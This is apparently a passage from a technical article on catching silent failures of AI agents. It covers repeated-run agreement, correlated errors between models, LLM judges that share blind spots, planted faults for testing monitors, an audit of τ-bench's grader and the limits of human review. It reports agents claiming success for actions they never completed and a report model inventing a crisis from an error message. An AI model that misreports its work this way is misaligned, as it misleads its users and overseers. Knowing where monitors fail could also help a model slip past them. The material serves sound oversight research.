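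Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings nevertheless helped agents on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with faulty tools, raising task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The warnings list other tools that can do the same step. A warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. In Dip and colleagues' count tasks, adding such a list to a warning reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%, though mainly because more agents answered "unknown". Warnings seem to work better when they tell the agent what else it can do.

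Sending every call twice and keeping the second response let agents complete 43.7% of ToolMaze tasks under silent faults, compared with 36.0% with SilentGuard. Half of those faults affect only the first call. But the method also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so it is unsafe for calls that change anything. It also doesn't help with faults that persist across calls. When Dip and colleagues sent each catalog query twice and showed the agent both counts, 74.9% of its answers were still wrong, because the catalog gave the same wrong count both times.

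## Agreement between repeated runs and between models

Repeating a tool call or a whole task exposes a fault only if the fault doesn't recur. Comparing runs is still attractive because it needs no formal rules, labelled failures or known answers. Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker described the idea in 1981, checking one program against a pseudo-oracle, which is a second program written independently. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but the tester accepts matching outputs even though both programs could be wrong. Testers also call this differential testing.

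Some safety-critical systems make the comparison while they run. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on different microprocessors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because stopping was safe.

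An operator can compare several runs of one agent, or runs of agents built on different models. Repeated runs differ because a model's output is partly random, so comparing them can expose mistakes that the agent makes only sometimes. A different model can also expose mistakes that the first one makes every time, unless it makes them too. The request and the database stay the same in every run, whereas a metamorphic test changes one of them. As in metamorphic tests, each run of an agent that can change data needs its own copy of the environment.

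### Random and systematic errors

The agreement score is the share of runs that give the most common result. For *k* runs of task *x*,

*s*(*x*) = max over results *a* of (number of runs that give *a*) / *k*

If three of five runs cancel the ticket, one refuses and one transfers the customer to a human, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing on each run of a task, independently of other runs, and that all failed runs of the same task give the same wrong result. Three runs will all be wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and all be right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. If the operator accepts a result only when all three runs agree, the operator will accept results for 52% of tasks, and about 1.5% of those results will be wrong.

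A second agent always handles the same 80% of tasks correctly and always fails the other 20% in the same way, so its runs agree even on the tasks it fails.

| | Every task fails in 20% of runs | 20% of tasks fail in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks on which three runs agree | 52% | 100% |
| Wrong results among those tasks | 1.5% | 20% |
| Wrong results after a majority vote | 10.4% | 20% |

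An operator who knows only the success rate can't tell which column applies.

In the airline example, comparing repeated runs reveals the mistake in variant A only if the agent looks up the booking in some runs. It reveals the false success in variant B if the agent makes the cancel call in some runs but not others. In variant C, runs with and without the lookup end in the same state, so comparing final states does not reveal that the cancellation was lucky. In variant D, the faulty tool would also return the June booking to a different model, so comparing runs or models does not reveal the fault.

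### Three runs of a search agent

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how well agreement works for agents that search documents. The agents answered 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from more than one passage. Their three tools let them search for titles, open a document and submit an answer. Each of four models attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total.

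When an agent used at most two different sequences of actions over its ten runs, its accuracy was 82% to 87%. When it used at least four, accuracy was 41% to 65%. Measures of variation detected wrong majority answers with AUROCs from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures may be slightly too high, because Mehta reports whichever measure worked best for each model. Asking the agents how confident they were worked much worse than measuring agreement. On 100 of the questions, AUROCs for three models were 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence and 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement.

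Difficulty accounts for part of the link between variation and failure, since a hard question can make an agent both vary more and fail more. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude.

Mehta then compared taking a majority vote of three runs with answering only if all three agree.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered |
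|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gained at most two points, and even ten runs gained only 4.4 points for Llama and nothing for Gemini. According to Mehta, voting helps little because one early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, commits the agent to a wrong path, and the agent tends to repeat that mistake in other runs.

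Requiring agreement helped three of the models more, but it withheld many good answers. Based on Claude's figures, the rule prevents about 11 wrong answers and withholds about 27 right ones per 100 questions. Disagreement would flag 59% of Claude's wrong answers and 33% of its right ones. About 12% of the answers that all three runs agreed on were wrong, compared with 1.5% in the example with random errors.

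Many of the remaining errors are systematic. Mehta calls a task consistent-wrong if the agent used at most two sequences of actions over ten runs and its majority answer was wrong. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of tasks were consistent-wrong. These tasks accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so comparing runs could reveal a smaller share of Claude's errors, though Claude made fewer overall. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because on hard questions about 30% of the consistent-wrong answers were right but worded differently from the reference answer, for example "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

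Variation in Gemini's actions predicted failure better than it did for any other model, but requiring its answers to agree gained almost nothing. The table implies that three runs gave the same wrong answer on about 17% of questions. Only 9% of Gemini's tasks were consistent-wrong, so it must often have reached the same wrong answer through different sequences of actions. An operator using Gemini would therefore do better to compare its actions across runs than its answers.

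These agents only read documents, so one run couldn't affect the next. Mehta notes that runs are no longer independent if earlier ones change a shared database. A second experiment measured how much run length varied on coding tasks. The larger set of tasks has no record of which runs succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreement predicts success for agents that change their environment.

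Three runs are also a very small sample. An answer that an agent gives only 37% of the time will still appear in all three runs about 5% of the time.

### Comparing the tool calls

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) studies agents with more varied tools. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools for contacts, calendars, email and similar jobs. To measure the similarity of two runs, Yagubyan counts how many tool names one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1.

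For example, one run might look up a booking and then cancel it, while another cancels it without looking it up. One insertion makes the sequences match, and the longer sequence has two calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The measure can therefore reveal an agent that looks up the booking only some of the time, even when every run ends in the right state, as in variant C.

Runs were correct 90.2% of the time when the average similarity across the ten runs was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Part of this difference comes from the grading, because Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it used all the required tools. A run that left one out was graded as a failure, and the omission usually lowered the similarity too.

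Agreement between runs on tool-call arguments did not predict success. Many differences were harmless, such as searching for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. That result doesn't apply to a tool that cancels bookings, where a different booking number cancels a different trip. Comparing end states avoids having to decide which arguments matter. Comparing closing messages word for word is not useful, since fewer than 5% matched.

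Disagreement can also come from a vague request. On deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the agreement between arguments fell from 0.72 to 0.52. An alarm on such a request may be false, but it could still be a good reason to ask the customer what they meant.

### Errors that survive larger models

Consistently wrong answers may persist as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions without tools. The study compared each answer with 15 more samples from the same model and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. As the models grew, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, while other errors became much rarer.

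Semantic entropy, one of the detectors tested, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low values follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, which are those that don't vary between samples. AUROC can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes do vary, and the detector then rates them as more likely to be wrong than the self-consistent errors.

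A second model may help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed one model's answers to another and trained a detector on both models' activations. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879.

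### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

The value of a second model depends on how often the two models fail together. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when some proposed testing critical programs by writing two versions and accepting any output on which the versions agreed. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had done this without checking the agreed outputs, so an error that both versions shared could have gone unnoticed.

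To measure such errors, they had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the least reliable succeeded on 99% of tests.

Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent, but they did so on 1,255. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Knight and Leveson, who had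 already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, attribute faults like this one to gaps in the programmers' knowledge.

Some of the 1,255 tests would still have raised an alarm. Each program produced 241 results per test, and two programs that both failed may have produced different wrong results.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents wrote 48 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common fault was in checking whether three radar points fit in a circle of a given size. The programs needed to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be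 larger. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. But one very poor program had caused more than half of the individual failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. When two of the three programs shared a fault, voting did not correct it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests.

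### How alike different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because when the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the method will count that as a shared error.

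The 60% can't be compared directly with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because the two figures have different denominators. The 60% is a share of the questions that both models got wrong, each of which had only three wrong options. The 9.6% is a share of all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly, and an error counts toward it only if the other model also made it consistently.

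Shared errors also affect LLM judges. Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had chosen the same one, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

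For programs, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. If one program fails *F₁* of *T* tests and another fails *F₂*, the expected number of shared failures under independence is

*E* = *F₁F₂* / *T*

If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share one failure on average by chance alone. Across problems, an average of 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. This calculation assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so some of the excess comes from tests that are hard for every program. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing ordinary and edge cases separately, and found even more overlap on the edge cases.

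They then let groups of programs vote and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that expected gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97 with voting, but GPT-OSS alone had 0.98.

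In this study, stronger models had less correlated failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference. Weak models often wrote programs that were too slow for large inputs, a simple fault that the strongest models avoided. On a multiple-choice question, every model that fails has to pick from the same few wrong answers. An operator therefore can't assume that better models, or models from different companies, will fail independently, and has to compare their failures on its own tasks.

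### When two checkers miss the same failure

An operator might have judges built on two different models read every transcript and send a run to a reviewer if either judge flags it. A failure then gets through only if both miss it. If the first judge misses a share *m₁* of failures, the second misses a share *m₂*, and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *m₁m₂*

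Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for one model that writes code and another that checks it. The same algebra works for two checkers:

*P*(both miss) = *m₁m₂* + Cov(*m₁*(*x*), *m₂*(*x*))

Here *m₁*(*x*) is the probability that the first checker misses failure *x*, and *m₁* is its average over all failures. The covariance is positive if failures that are hard for one checker also tend to be hard for the other. The formula assumes that, for any one failure, whether the first checker misses it doesn't affect whether the second does.

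Take two judges that each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 4%. Now suppose that 80% of failures are easy and 20% are hard, and that each judge misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Each still misses 20% overall, since 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. But the share that both miss is

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.008 + 0.072 = 0.08

or 8%, twice as many as under independence. The covariance is the difference, 0.04. In the worst case, both judges miss exactly the same failures, the joint miss rate is 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. If 500 of 10,000 runs fail, the two judges together let 20, 40 or 100 failures through in these three cases, although each judge tested separately looks the same every time.

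The second judge also adds false alarms. If each judge flags 10% of good runs and their false alarms are independent, at least one of them flags 19% of good runs.

Ghanem suggests dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the checkers failed independently. In the example with easy and hard failures, the ratio is 2. To calculate it, an operator has to record which checkers miss each of a set of known failures, because the separate miss rates don't show how often checkers miss the same one.

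The ratio is likely to be above 1 for two LLM judges. Advani found that several judges gave too much credit to confident wording, and another judge with the same tendency would probably miss many of the same false successes. A program that compares the database before and after the run isn't affected by confident wording, because it doesn't read the agent's closing message. Ghanem similarly argues that deterministic tools can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. Two checks that use different evidence are therefore better than two models that read the same transcript.

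### A policy that every model misreads

Under the full airline policy, insurance covers cancellation only for health or weather reasons. Suppose that every available model overlooks this limit and lets any insured customer cancel. A customer then asks to cancel an insured ticket because a meeting has moved. If five models are each run ten times on this request, all fifty runs wrongly cancel the ticket, and the agreement score is 1.

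Requests on which the models agree can even be slightly more likely to involve such a misreading than requests overall. Suppose that requests are spread evenly over 100 policy clauses, and that every model misreads 5 of them in the same way. On the other 95, the models agree on the right result for 80% of requests and disagree on the rest. Overall, 5% of requests involve a misread clause. Among requests on which the models agree, the share is 5 / (5 + 76), or 6.2%, because the models always agree on the clauses they misread.

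The closest evidence on how often models give the same wrong answer comes from law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models had to answer from memory, whereas an airline's agent has the policy in front of it. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the most common wrong option. This figure can be high by chance when few models fail, since two models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. Still, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

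Using disagreement as an alarm gives a more favourable result. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions, and all were wrong on only 5. If the operator had accepted only unanimous answers, at most 5 of about 100 would have been wrong. But the alarm would have fired on at least 205 questions, partly because the group included weak models. The five shared errors also weren't all clear misreadings, since one question required a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine.

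Misreadings shared by every model may therefore be uncommon, but more runs or more models of the same kind won't reveal them. A language model that compiles the policy into gates may make the same mistake. Ghanem argues that people must keep authority over what a specification should require. For the airline, someone who knows what the insurance is meant to cover has to decide whether a moved meeting counts. That decision can then go into the policy and the gate.

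## Testing the checks and using human reviewers

A gate can still be broken after someone has decided what its rule means and a programmer has built it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which 67 automated checks did nothing for months. Their code was in a field that the checking program didn't read, so the program ran an empty string, got no error and reported a pass.

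*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) points out that every test run uses the oracle without testing it. False alarms tend to draw attention, because a gate that blocks good calls, like the baggage gate with 5% precision, gives customers a reason to complain. A check that accepts everything is harder to notice, because on a system without faults it gives the same results as a working check.

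### Planting known faults

Since the 1970s, testers have used mutation testing to evaluate their tests. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and reruns the tests. If a test fails, the test suite has detected the altered program, or mutant. The share of mutants that a suite detects is its mutation score. Some changes, such as replacing 2*x* with *x* + *x*, don't affect the program's results, so no test of those results can detect them.

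An operator could remove the insurance condition from the cancellation gate and rerun the gate's tests. If every test customer has insurance, the tests will all still pass, which shows that they don't check the condition.

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 such changes to ten systems of cooperating agents. Some removed a restriction on which tools an agent could use, and others removed a step in which one agent hands work to another. The best of the ordinary test suites had a mutation score of 0.72 for detecting changed coordination, but only 0.56 for detecting forbidden tool calls. Suites that mainly checked whether the task succeeded caught only about half of the permission violations.

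An operator can test a monitor that reads transcripts by planting the faults in a good run. In the good run, the agent looks up the September booking, reads that it is insured, cancels it and confirms. Deleting the cancel call but keeping the confirmation creates variant B. Deleting the lookup creates variant C, and deleting the lookup and setting the insurance field to "no" creates variant A. For variant D, the operator makes the lookup return the June booking and has the agent cancel that one. Mohammadi replays the edited calls in a fresh copy of the environment so that the tool results match the calls.

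The monitor reads the clean originals as well, and its score is the difference between the two flag rates, as in Mohammadi's experiment:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

If a monitor flags 45 of 50 faulty runs and 40 of the 50 originals, its recall is 90% but Δ is only 0.1. The judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 84% of the planted faults that led to a wrong outcome, but Δ for those faults was 0.39. For faults that left the outcome intact, its recall was 45% and Δ was 0.05.

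Recall can also change for reasons unrelated to detection. When Mohammadi reran a reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that runs the model, Δ stayed at zero, but the judge's recall on faults that don't affect the reply fell from 34–76%, depending on the type of fault, to 20–26%.

An operator can also record which planted faults the existing outcome check already catches, to measure how much a monitor adds to that check. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants faults in the runs of medical agents and labels each fault by whether the benchmark's own grader still passes the run.

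### How planted faults differ from natural ones

A monitor may catch planted faults more easily than natural ones. Mohammadi let a model handle 60 support cases and used rules and an outcome check to find 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. A judge told to check every step flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 natural ones. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a resolution, a pattern that appeared in none of the planted faults.

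The sample is small, and the same model acted as agent and judge. The rules also couldn't detect two of the six types of planted fault, so natural examples of those two types may have gone unnoticed. Still, a monitor's average recall on planted faults depends on the mix the tester chose. Mohammadi planted 50 of each type, but nearly all of an agent's own failures may be of one type. Recall for each type is therefore more useful than the average.

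Editing a run to plant a fault can also leave clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply stated the right one, because the edit hadn't changed the reply. In all 20 refunds the model made when it handled cases itself, its reply stated the amount it had refunded. A judge that reads every step could therefore catch the planted fault from a contradiction that real runs may not contain.

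Swapping the instructions of two successful runs creates examples of failure without editing the runs. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people wrote pairs of closely related instructions for desktop tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Pairing a recording with the other instruction gives a coherent run that does the wrong task. An airline could pair a run that correctly cancels a June booking with a request to cancel the September one.

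The best judge on the harder part of the benchmark was GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the recording. It rejected 90% of the mismatched runs and accepted 72% of the good ones. But swapping only produces runs that do a different task well, so it wouldn't produce one in which the agent claims to have cancelled something it hadn't.

### Auditing a benchmark's grader

Chen applied fault injection to the grader of τ-bench. The audit has eight checks. Five are invariants, which must hold for any task:

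- Calling the grader must not change the state it grades.
- Grading the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The verdict must not depend on the order in which runs are graded.
- If the grader hits an error partway through, it must restore the state and report the error.
- After a session ends, the environment must still hold the state the agent left, with no extra actions recorded.

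The other three are controls with known answers. The grader must reject a run in which the agent accomplishes nothing, and one in which it states the required information without making the required changes. The grader must accept the reference solution, and it must also accept a permitted alternative spelling of a required answer.

Chen then injected seven classes of defect into the grader, using 21 versions in all. The tests covered τ-bench's retail and airline domains, which share one grader, and a small synthetic domain, giving 63 cases. A separate set of probes could distinguish the altered grader from the correct one in 57 of them.

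| Injected defect | Separable cases | Invariants detect it | Controls detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Restores the database only if no error occurs | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Restores the database but not the list of actions | 9 | Yes | No |
| Verdict depends on the order of grading | 9 | Yes | No |
| Accepts every run | 9 | No | Yes, except one version |
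| Ignores the database | 7 | No | Yes |
| Rejects harmless differences in spelling | 5 | No | Yes |

The audit detected 54 of the 57 separable cases and raised no false alarm on the correct grader. In each of the three domains, it missed the version of the grader that suppresses its own errors. The audit can test its invariant about errors only when an error surfaces, and none did, so it recorded that invariant as "not applicable" rather than violated. Chen wrote all the defects, so 54 of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown defects the audit would find.

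It did find a real one in τ-bench's reward function. To grade a run, the function computes a fingerprint of the agent's final database. It then resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the resulting fingerprint with the agent's. The verdict is correct, but the function never restores the agent's database.

The benchmark's own runner uses that verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the defect doesn't affect it. But Chen's harness graded each run a second time after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader compared that solution with itself, and even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check. Chen calls this an integration failure, caused by an unsafe side effect in the benchmark and the second reading in Chen's harness, and doesn't claim that the benchmark's runner inflates scores.

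Chen corrected the results by replaying the recorded tool calls of all 4,320 runs on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results exactly. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 runs changed from success to failure and none changed from failure to success.

| Agent | Recorded success | Success after replay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
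| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The error also distorted the agents' ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, by a margin small enough to be chance, but came third after the correction. Anyone testing a monitor against the recorded labels would have counted most of the real failures as successes, and the monitor's correct alarms on those runs as false alarms.

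Grading a finished run twice would have revealed the defect, and this test requires no model or person. Chen recommends running the test automatically whenever the harness changes. The full audit needs more access, and it failed on a second benchmark, AppWorld, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state that the controls require.

### Errors in the answer key

A grader can pass all eight checks even when the reference answer it uses is wrong. For example, if the reference solution cancels a flight that policy forbids cancelling, the control only confirms that the grader accepts this solution. The grader will then reject an agent that correctly refuses to cancel it.

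Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. The team excluded the other 24 for problems with grading or with the task itself. Some answer keys had wrong passenger details or values of the wrong type, and others broke the policy, as Cuadron and colleagues also found. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

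Experiments that use all 50 tasks can therefore contain correct runs labelled as failures and policy violations labelled as successes.

Human labels contain errors too. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the benchmark's annotators had marked as successes, and the expert judged 8 of them failures. In one of the 8, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

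The harness can also cause a failure that is labeled as the agent's. In one part of a benchmark examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the harness rather than an agent produced the graded answer in almost half the runs.

### What human review costs

When no program can decide whether a run was right, a person has to. Barr and colleagues call the effort of writing oracles and judging results the "human oracle cost". Testers can reduce it by using fewer test cases, or ones that are shorter or easier to understand. In one study Barr and colleagues cite, people judged test results faster and more accurately when the test data was readable text instead of random characters.

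The airline could shorten a case by showing the reviewer only the customer's request, the cancel call and the lookups before it. It could make the case easier to understand by putting the policy's insurance clause beside the booking record. The agent's own closing message is too unreliable to use as the summary.

Reviewing long runs is slow. Lù and colleagues report that reviewing 850 mismatched recordings took 212.5 hours of work, or 15 minutes each. Confirming success was difficult even though people had made every recording to carry out its instruction. The researchers dropped 327 of 850 candidate successes because they couldn't resolve the reviewers' concerns.

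### Reviewing flagged runs or a random sample

An operator with limited time has to choose which runs people read. Reviewing flagged runs finds failures faster than reviewing runs at random, even though a smaller share of flags are correct when failures are rare. It also measures that share, called precision. But it can't show how many failures the automatic checks missed, because those are in unflagged runs. To estimate that number, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

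Suppose the checks flag 500 of 10,000 runs and reviewers confirm 250 failures among them. The reviewers then read 300 random runs from the 9,500 that the checks didn't flag, and find no failures. If a share *p* of the unflagged runs had failed, the probability of drawing 300 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

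So the missed-failure rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as about 1%. A useful approximation for *n* reviewed runs without a failure is 3/*n*. (This is a one-sided bound. The 3.6% for Mohammadi's 100 clean runs comes from a two-sided interval, and the one-sided figure would be 3.0%.)

A failure rate of 1% across 9,500 runs would mean 95 missed failures. The checks would then have caught 250 of 345 failures, a recall of 72%. The checks could therefore miss more than a quarter of all failures even when the sample contains none.

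If the reviewers had found three failures among the 300 runs, the best estimate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. That corresponds to 20 to 275 missed failures and a recall of 93% to 48%. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no failures. At 15 minutes each, those would take 750 hours to review, compared with 75 hours for 300 runs. A customer-service conversation may take less time to review than a long desktop recording, but the number of runs needed is the same.

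Customer complaints can't replace the random sample. In variant A, the customer wanted the cancellation and got it, so they have no reason to complain.

### Eight weeks of incidents in production

Wu's study of the personal-assistant system shows how silent failures were discovered outside a benchmark. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as compiling a daily digest, and sent the results to its one user, who also operated it. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks of its configuration and behaviour. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in which something failed while every automated indicator showed normal operation.

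In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error message ended up in the data for a nightly report. The model that wrote the report turned the message into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the automated checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them and could have given partial warning of two. No check covered the kind of problem behind 12 of the 15. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again. Automated checks in this system were therefore good at stopping known failures from recurring but poor at catching new ones.

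About 70% of the silent failures were found when a person read the output and noticed something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because Wu would not have counted a failure as silent if a test had caught it right away. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, and this kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. A language model that reviewed each day's output also found real problems, including two bugs in itself.

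All of this comes from one system with one unusually attentive operator, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing from the data.

The system's operators now plant a violation whenever they add a check, to confirm that the check detects it. They found the 67 empty checks when a new check failed this test.

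### How well people detect silent failures

Wu's incidents don't show what share of failures a reviewer catches, even if people found most of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured that share for short programming tasks. An agent wrote Python code for 36 participants, who could read it, test it and ask for changes before submitting it. Some of the code had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

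Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%). The share they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% figure is specific to this set of defects.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the given example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in 5 of those they didn't recognise the defect. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should be zero.

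Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1-of-11 result comes from only six people, so the evidence that vigilance fades this quickly is weak.

In one of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used different summaries of a web-browsing agent's work to judge whether its answers were right. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these rates aren't strictly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong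 answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list of requirements and tested it on 12 other people. They found errors faster with it, but their accuracy was about the same (77%, compared with 73% with the standard display). When they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard display. The new interface put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even if it wasn't.

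Reviewers with clear criteria can be consistent. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI used a list of requirements to judge long runs by computer-use agents. Two students who judged the same run agreed 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent, about whether the task had been completed. But two reviewers may agree because both overlooked the same mistake.

Many people don't read whole transcripts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described spot-checking their agents' work. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure in 72% of failed runs, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Pointing reviewers to such contradictions might help more than giving them a summary of the agent's work.

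None of these studies measures how often reviewers catch policy violations in long customer-service transcripts. An operator can measure this by planting faulty runs among the ones its reviewers read. If reviewers catch only 39% of failures, finding none in the random sample of 300 runs gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2.5% instead of 1%, or roughly 240 missed failures among the 9,500 unflagged runs. The true number could be higher still, because the automatic checks missed any failures in that sample, and people may also find them harder to spot.
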